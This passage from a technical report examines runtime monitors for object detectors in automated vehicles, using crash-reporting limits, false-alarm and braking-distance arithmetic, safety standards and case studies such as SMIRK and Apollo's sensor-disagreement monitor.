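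The second recall covers nearly 4,000 robotaxis and followed several incidents in which the cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A detector that treats traffic cones as background could cause this, but so could a planner that receives every cone detection and doesn't treat the cones as a road closure. The public description doesn't show which happened, so neither recall can count as a detection failure that a monitor should have caught, or as proof that Waymo's detectors were working.

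### Why crash reports can't give a failure rate

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance was in use. These reports are useful for finding problems, and four of them led to the Tesla investigation, but they are much less useful for measuring how often a system fails.

Some crashes are missing from the records. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when NTSB investigators contacted it after a month.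 Its cars sent data back to the company, but Ford hadn't designed that system to transmit crash data.

Companies can also have details of a report redacted. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, but other details are withheld. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same lack of detail about three other deaths. The withheld details may be the ones most needed to judge a monitor, such as whether the car detected what it hit and whether it alerted the driver.

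The number of miles driven is also missing from the crash data. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. The rate would be about 1.2 crashes per million miles if drivers used it for 200 million miles that month, but about 0.3 if they used it for 800 million. Sierra Espeland (2026), presenting NHTSA's tally of 1,493 crashes with more highly automated vehicles, states that the figures are not claims about safety.

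The regulator has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help estimate the overall crash rate. It hasn't asked for mileage in fog or glare, so the crash rate in poor visibility would remain unknown.

Even complete crash reports with full mileage would leave out the monitor's successes, because there is usually no crash to report when an alert comes in time and the driver takes over. Suppose one monitor misses 10 of 10,000 stretches of bad visibility and another misses 10 of 20. If nine of the misses end in a crash in each case, the crash reports look the same, although the first monitor fails 0.1% of the time and the second 50%. The counts of hits and misses that the agency requested from Tesla would be far more informative, provided the test images resemble the conditions its cars meet on the road.

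## How good must a monitor be to count in a safety argument?

Carmakers have to argue that a system is safe before crash statistics exist. They do this with a safety case, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. A monitor can support that argument only if its makers know four things that an AUROC does not provide: what share of dangerous misses the monitor catches, how often it raises a false alarm, how long it takes and what the car does next.

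### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a camera records 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the detector makes a dangerous miss in one frame out of 1,000. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95% of these misses and wrongly flags 5% of the good frames. That 5% is optimistic, since TRIM had to flag 76% of good frames to catch the same share of misses.

| Frames in one hour | Flagged | Not flagged |
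|---|---|---|
| Dangerous miss | 34 | 2 |
| Good | 1,798 | 34,166 |

Only about 2% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Improving the detector lowers the share of real alarms. If it missed something in only one frame out of 10,000, about 0.2% of alarms would be real.

There are 53 false alarms for every real one, so a response is worthwhile only if acting on a real alarm prevents more harm than 53 needless responses cause. Briefly giving more weight to the radar might pass that test, but emergency braking would not.

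### What does waiting for more frames cost?

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, the monitor would flag three good frames in a row with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125, which would give about 4.5 false alarms an hour.

A car at 100 km/h moves only 2.8 metres between frames, so the low sun or odd building that caused a false alarm in one frame is usually still in view in the next. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) point out in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* that a vehicle's inputs are correlated over time, so statistical tests that ignore the order of the frames don't directly apply.

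If a flagged good frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 1,800 false flags form about 180 runs averaging ten frames each. Of these runs, 81% last at least three frames, which leaves about 146 false alarms an hour, or one every 25 seconds.

At 100 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres in the 0.2 seconds between the first and third flagged frames. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it then needs 55 metres to stop. With this delay, a car that would have stopped just short of a pedestrian hits them at about 32 km/h. The delay adds to the others between a hazard and a response, such as those NHTSA asked Tesla to list.

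Cai and Koutsoukos tried two ways of getting more evidence. One monitor uses a sliding window of recent frames. The other generates several variants of the current frame and tests each, which avoids waiting for more frames, but the variants can't contain evidence that the original frame lacks. In simulated emergency braking, where rain disturbed the car's estimate of the distance ahead, they report very few false alarms and a detection delay of under one second. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in one second, which is half the braking distance.

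A monitor's run time matters too. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers give run times, and even fewer give the worst case. The worst case matters because a monitor that averages 5 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300 will sometimes be three frames late.

### What can the car do after an alarm?

Slowing down is the mildest response. Going from 100 to 80 km/h cuts the braking distance from 55 to 35 metres, which gives the detector or another sensor more time to find whatever is there. But if the car slowed down 146 times an hour for no reason, its driver would probably switch the system off.

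Braking hard endangers the people behind. A driver following one second behind at 100 km/h has a gap of 28 metres. If they take 1.5 seconds to react, they travel 42 metres before braking, so the cars collide if both brake equally hard.

The car can also rely more on a different sensor, which makes sense when glare blinds a camera but the radar still works. However, radar is much worse at identifying objects, and the second sensor may have its own blind spot.

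UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts a manoeuvre to minimise risk. A car at 100 km/h covers 278 metres in that time. Ten seconds may be enough for a fog bank the system recognises from far away, but not for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. A driverless taxi has nobody to hand over to, and if it stops in its lane just after a bend, it becomes a hazard itself.

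The best response also depends on what the monitor flags. A car can keep clear of a single flagged bounding box, but an alarm about the whole frame only justifies driving more cautiously in general.

### What do the standards ask for?

The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. A detector can miss a pedestrian while working as designed, and ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers identify hazards and the conditions that trigger them, test known dangerous scenarios, and look for unknown ones. They keep changing the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Adding a monitor is one possible change, and the developers would have to show that it reduces the risk.

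ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends safety engineering to AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and their performance after release. UL 4600 requires a full safety case for highly automated vehicles. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) note in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* that the standard doesn't prescribe any particular technology. None of these standards sets a minimum AUROC. They use "monitoring" to mean tracking vehicles after release to find out whether the safety case still holds, which is broader than an alarm in the car.

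These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but UN regulations bind the countries that apply them. UN countries had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems that would go beyond lane keeping and rely heavily on safety cases.

Developers therefore have to set their own targets. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The 15% risk at 50% coverage in Henriksson and colleagues' segmentation tests is a similarly measurable target.

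Proving that a monitor meets its target takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of dangerous misses, engineers need 59 independent misses, and the monitor must catch all of them. If it fails to catch one, they need 93 in total, and it must catch the other 92.

Assuming a convenient distribution doesn't replace this testing. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) criticises monitors that assume Gaussian features without justification. Under that assumption, only 0.3% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. The paper recommends Chebyshev's inequality because it holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but the inequality guarantees only that the share is at most one ninth, or about 11%.

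### SMIRK, a complete safety case for a small system

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues published its code along with a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. They limited the operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The main claim is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

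The system works in this order:

1. The radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, checks whether the image is unlike the training data.
4. A set of simple rules removes physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians.
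5. If the evidence is strong enough, the car brakes.

The autoencoder is the OOD monitor, and it runs only after YOLOv5 detects a person. It can stop the car from braking for a traffic cone that YOLOv5 mistook for a person, but it can't help when YOLOv5 misses a real person. It could even cause a miss. Once it rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly in every later frame, so one false alarm about a real pedestrian could cancel the braking.

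Borg and colleagues worried about needless braking because they judged that a driver can easily brake if SMIRK misses someone, but can hardly counteract sudden braking by the car. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a car without a driver.

The safety case sets numerical requirements for pedestrian recognition, including these:

- It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
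- In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame.

The third requirement is stricter than the first. If misses were independent and occurred in 7% of frames, only about 96% of sequences would pass. For 99% to pass, the miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3%. None of the requirements sets the share of unfamiliar objects that the OOD monitor has to reject, the figure Hodge and colleagues would want.

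The evidence comes from 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes representing unknown objects. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three adult figures and kept others, including a child, for the final tests. Engineers from a company not involved in training the detector led those tests. For the complete braking system, the team designed 38 scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, plus versions with slightly different speeds and distances.

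Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using a simulator especially limits the value of the negative examples. The unknown objects are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, a poor substitute for a deer or a mattress. They also switch the monitor off for objects within 10 metres because its results on close-up images are "highly unreliable". SMIRK isn't designed to recognise people sitting or lying on the road. They consider the evidence sufficient for the narrow conditions they chose, but say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Even this small system required 34 safety documents and other items of evidence.

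### Is an alarm useful if the detector is right?

A car's safety case rests on assumptions about where and how it will drive, and the evidence doesn't apply outside those conditions. An out-of-distribution alarm can be useful for marking that boundary, even when the detector has made no mistake. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out-of-distribution" as if it meant "unsafe", and an alarm raised when the detector was correct shouldn't count as a detected error.

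In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) test the two purposes separately, using a YOLOv5 detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first of their three monitors checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned operating limits. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges with those of the training images. The third checks whether the detector's internal values fall inside boxes built from its correct detections, much as BAM does.

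They ran all three on 2,212 simulated images, and the detector made an error on 20.2% of them. The table converts their published rates into risk and coverage.

| Monitor | Images accepted | Errors among accepted images | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.2% | – |
| Operating limits | 80% | 19.6% | 22% |
| Image appearance | 81% | 19.9% | 21% |
| Detector's internal values | 89% | 18.1% | 38% |
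| Operating limits and internal values | 72% | 17.6% | 27% |
| All three | 59% | 17.7% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors reject 48% of the detector's errors, but they also reject 39% of the images it gets right. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Adding the appearance monitor to the other two lowers coverage from 72% to 59% without making the accepted images any more reliable, although Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other.

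The appearance monitor rejects many more images when they are corrupted. In the strongest simulated fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. Errors were about as common among the rejected images as among all the foggy ones, so the monitor detected fog but did not identify which foggy images would cause an error. Those rejections are correct if the safety case excludes dense fog, but most are needless if the aim is to catch errors.

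These results come from a simple appearance check and a strict definition of an error (an IoU below 0.7), so a more sophisticated monitor could do better. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

### When the monitor and the detector fail together

Adding a monitor to a safety case often involves multiplying the detector's failure rate by the monitor's. The monitor's rate needs to be measured on the detector's own misses. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one encounter out of 1,000, and a benchmark shows that the monitor fails to flag 5% of unfamiliar inputs. Multiplying these rates gives one unflagged miss in 20,000 encounters. But if the monitor fails to flag 60% of the pedestrians that this detector misses, the true figure is about one in 1,700.

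The two rates are likely to differ when the monitor uses the detector's features, because it then lacks any information the detector has discarded. Hodge and colleagues distinguish monitors built into a model, whose performance is tied to the model's, from separate monitors "wrapped" around it, which they say give independent predictions. They put a Mahalanobis monitor in the second group. Its calculation is separate, but it works from the detector's features, so it can still fail on the same inputs as the detector.

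In an extreme example from Dario and colleagues' noise test, the detector was wrong on 82% of images with the strongest noise. The monitor that checks the detector's internal values flagged 46% of the images the detector got right, but only 6% of those it got wrong. This is probably because the noise often hid the runway completely, leaving no box for this monitor to evaluate. The appearance monitor, which doesn't use the detector, rejected all of these images.

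Cheng and colleagues list three kinds of check that don't rely on the network's internal features: comparison with another source, comparison with knowledge such as the laws of physics, and consistency over time. Antonante and colleagues applied the first and third to the whole perception system of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving project, in a simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, then combines the results.

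The monitor runs 18 tests, three on each of six pairs of outputs, such as camera and radar. The tests check whether the two outputs contain the same number of obstacles in the area both cover, whether the obstacles' positions agree to within 2.5 metres, and whether their classes match. A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which output is at fault, so a second step uses all the results to infer the most likely combination of faults.

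That step can identify the wrong component as faulty. If the radar reports a deer while the camera and LiDAR report nothing, the simplest explanation is a single fault, a false radar detection. But the other two sensors may both have missed a real deer. A car designed for caution would slow down in response to the disagreement, without first identifying the faulty sensor.

The best method overall correctly identified the state of each possible fault about 93% of the time and took less than 4 milliseconds. When the task was only to raise an alarm if any fault was present, basic rules worked about as well as the more complex methods.

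In one simulation, a deer crossed in front of the car. The radar detected it and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at about 30 km/h and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor gave an average of 7.54 seconds' warning with no false alarms.

However, the alarm stopped briefly as the car approached. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but neither the LiDAR nor the camera detected it. Both reported zero obstacles, so there was no disagreement to detect. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the monitor could store earlier detections of the deer, since an animal is unlikely to vanish just because it leaves one sensor's view.

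They also calculated that the monitor is guaranteed to correctly identify up to five simultaneous faults if every comparison reliably exposes a fault, but only up to three if a comparison can pass when both outputs are wrong. Under still weaker assumptions about the tests, there is no guarantee. Using more sensors helps only to the extent that they fail at different times.

### What if there is no separate detector?

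Some driving systems use a single end-to-end network that turns sensor data directly into steering and speed, or into a planned path. Such a network may not output a list of objects, in which case engineers have no missing boxes to use as training labels and no pairs of object lists to compare.

A monitor can measure how unfamiliar an input is. Cai and Koutsoukos monitored an end-to-end driving network in the CARLA simulator, using separate networks trained on the same driving images. Their monitor detected attacks in which lines painted on the road made the car follow a path chosen by the attacker. They also gave more weight to the parts of the image that most affected the driving output, so that an unusual building beside the road would matter less than an unusual mark in the lane. This weighting makes the alarm more relevant to driving, but if the driving network fails to respond to a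 pedestrian, the monitor will also give that pedestrian little weight.

Rahman and colleagues' survey describes early introspective monitors that learned to predict errors in a network's steering angle, or to recognise conditions in which its speed and steering would be unreliable. In another experiment, run in a simulator, a measure of a network's uncertainty showed promise as a warning of an approaching crash.

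Errors are harder to define for a steering network than for a detector, though. A driver can safely pass a parked van at several distances, so a steering angle that differs from a human's isn't necessarily wrong. Conversely, a network that hasn't responded to a child behind the van may steer as a human would until the child steps out.

An independent obstacle check, like the LiDAR search used to build CODA, avoids some of these problems. It could raise an alarm if the planned path runs through something solid, but it would not predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. Some end-to-end networks also output boxes for engineers to inspect. However, a correct box around the child doesn't prove that the network used that information when it chose the path.
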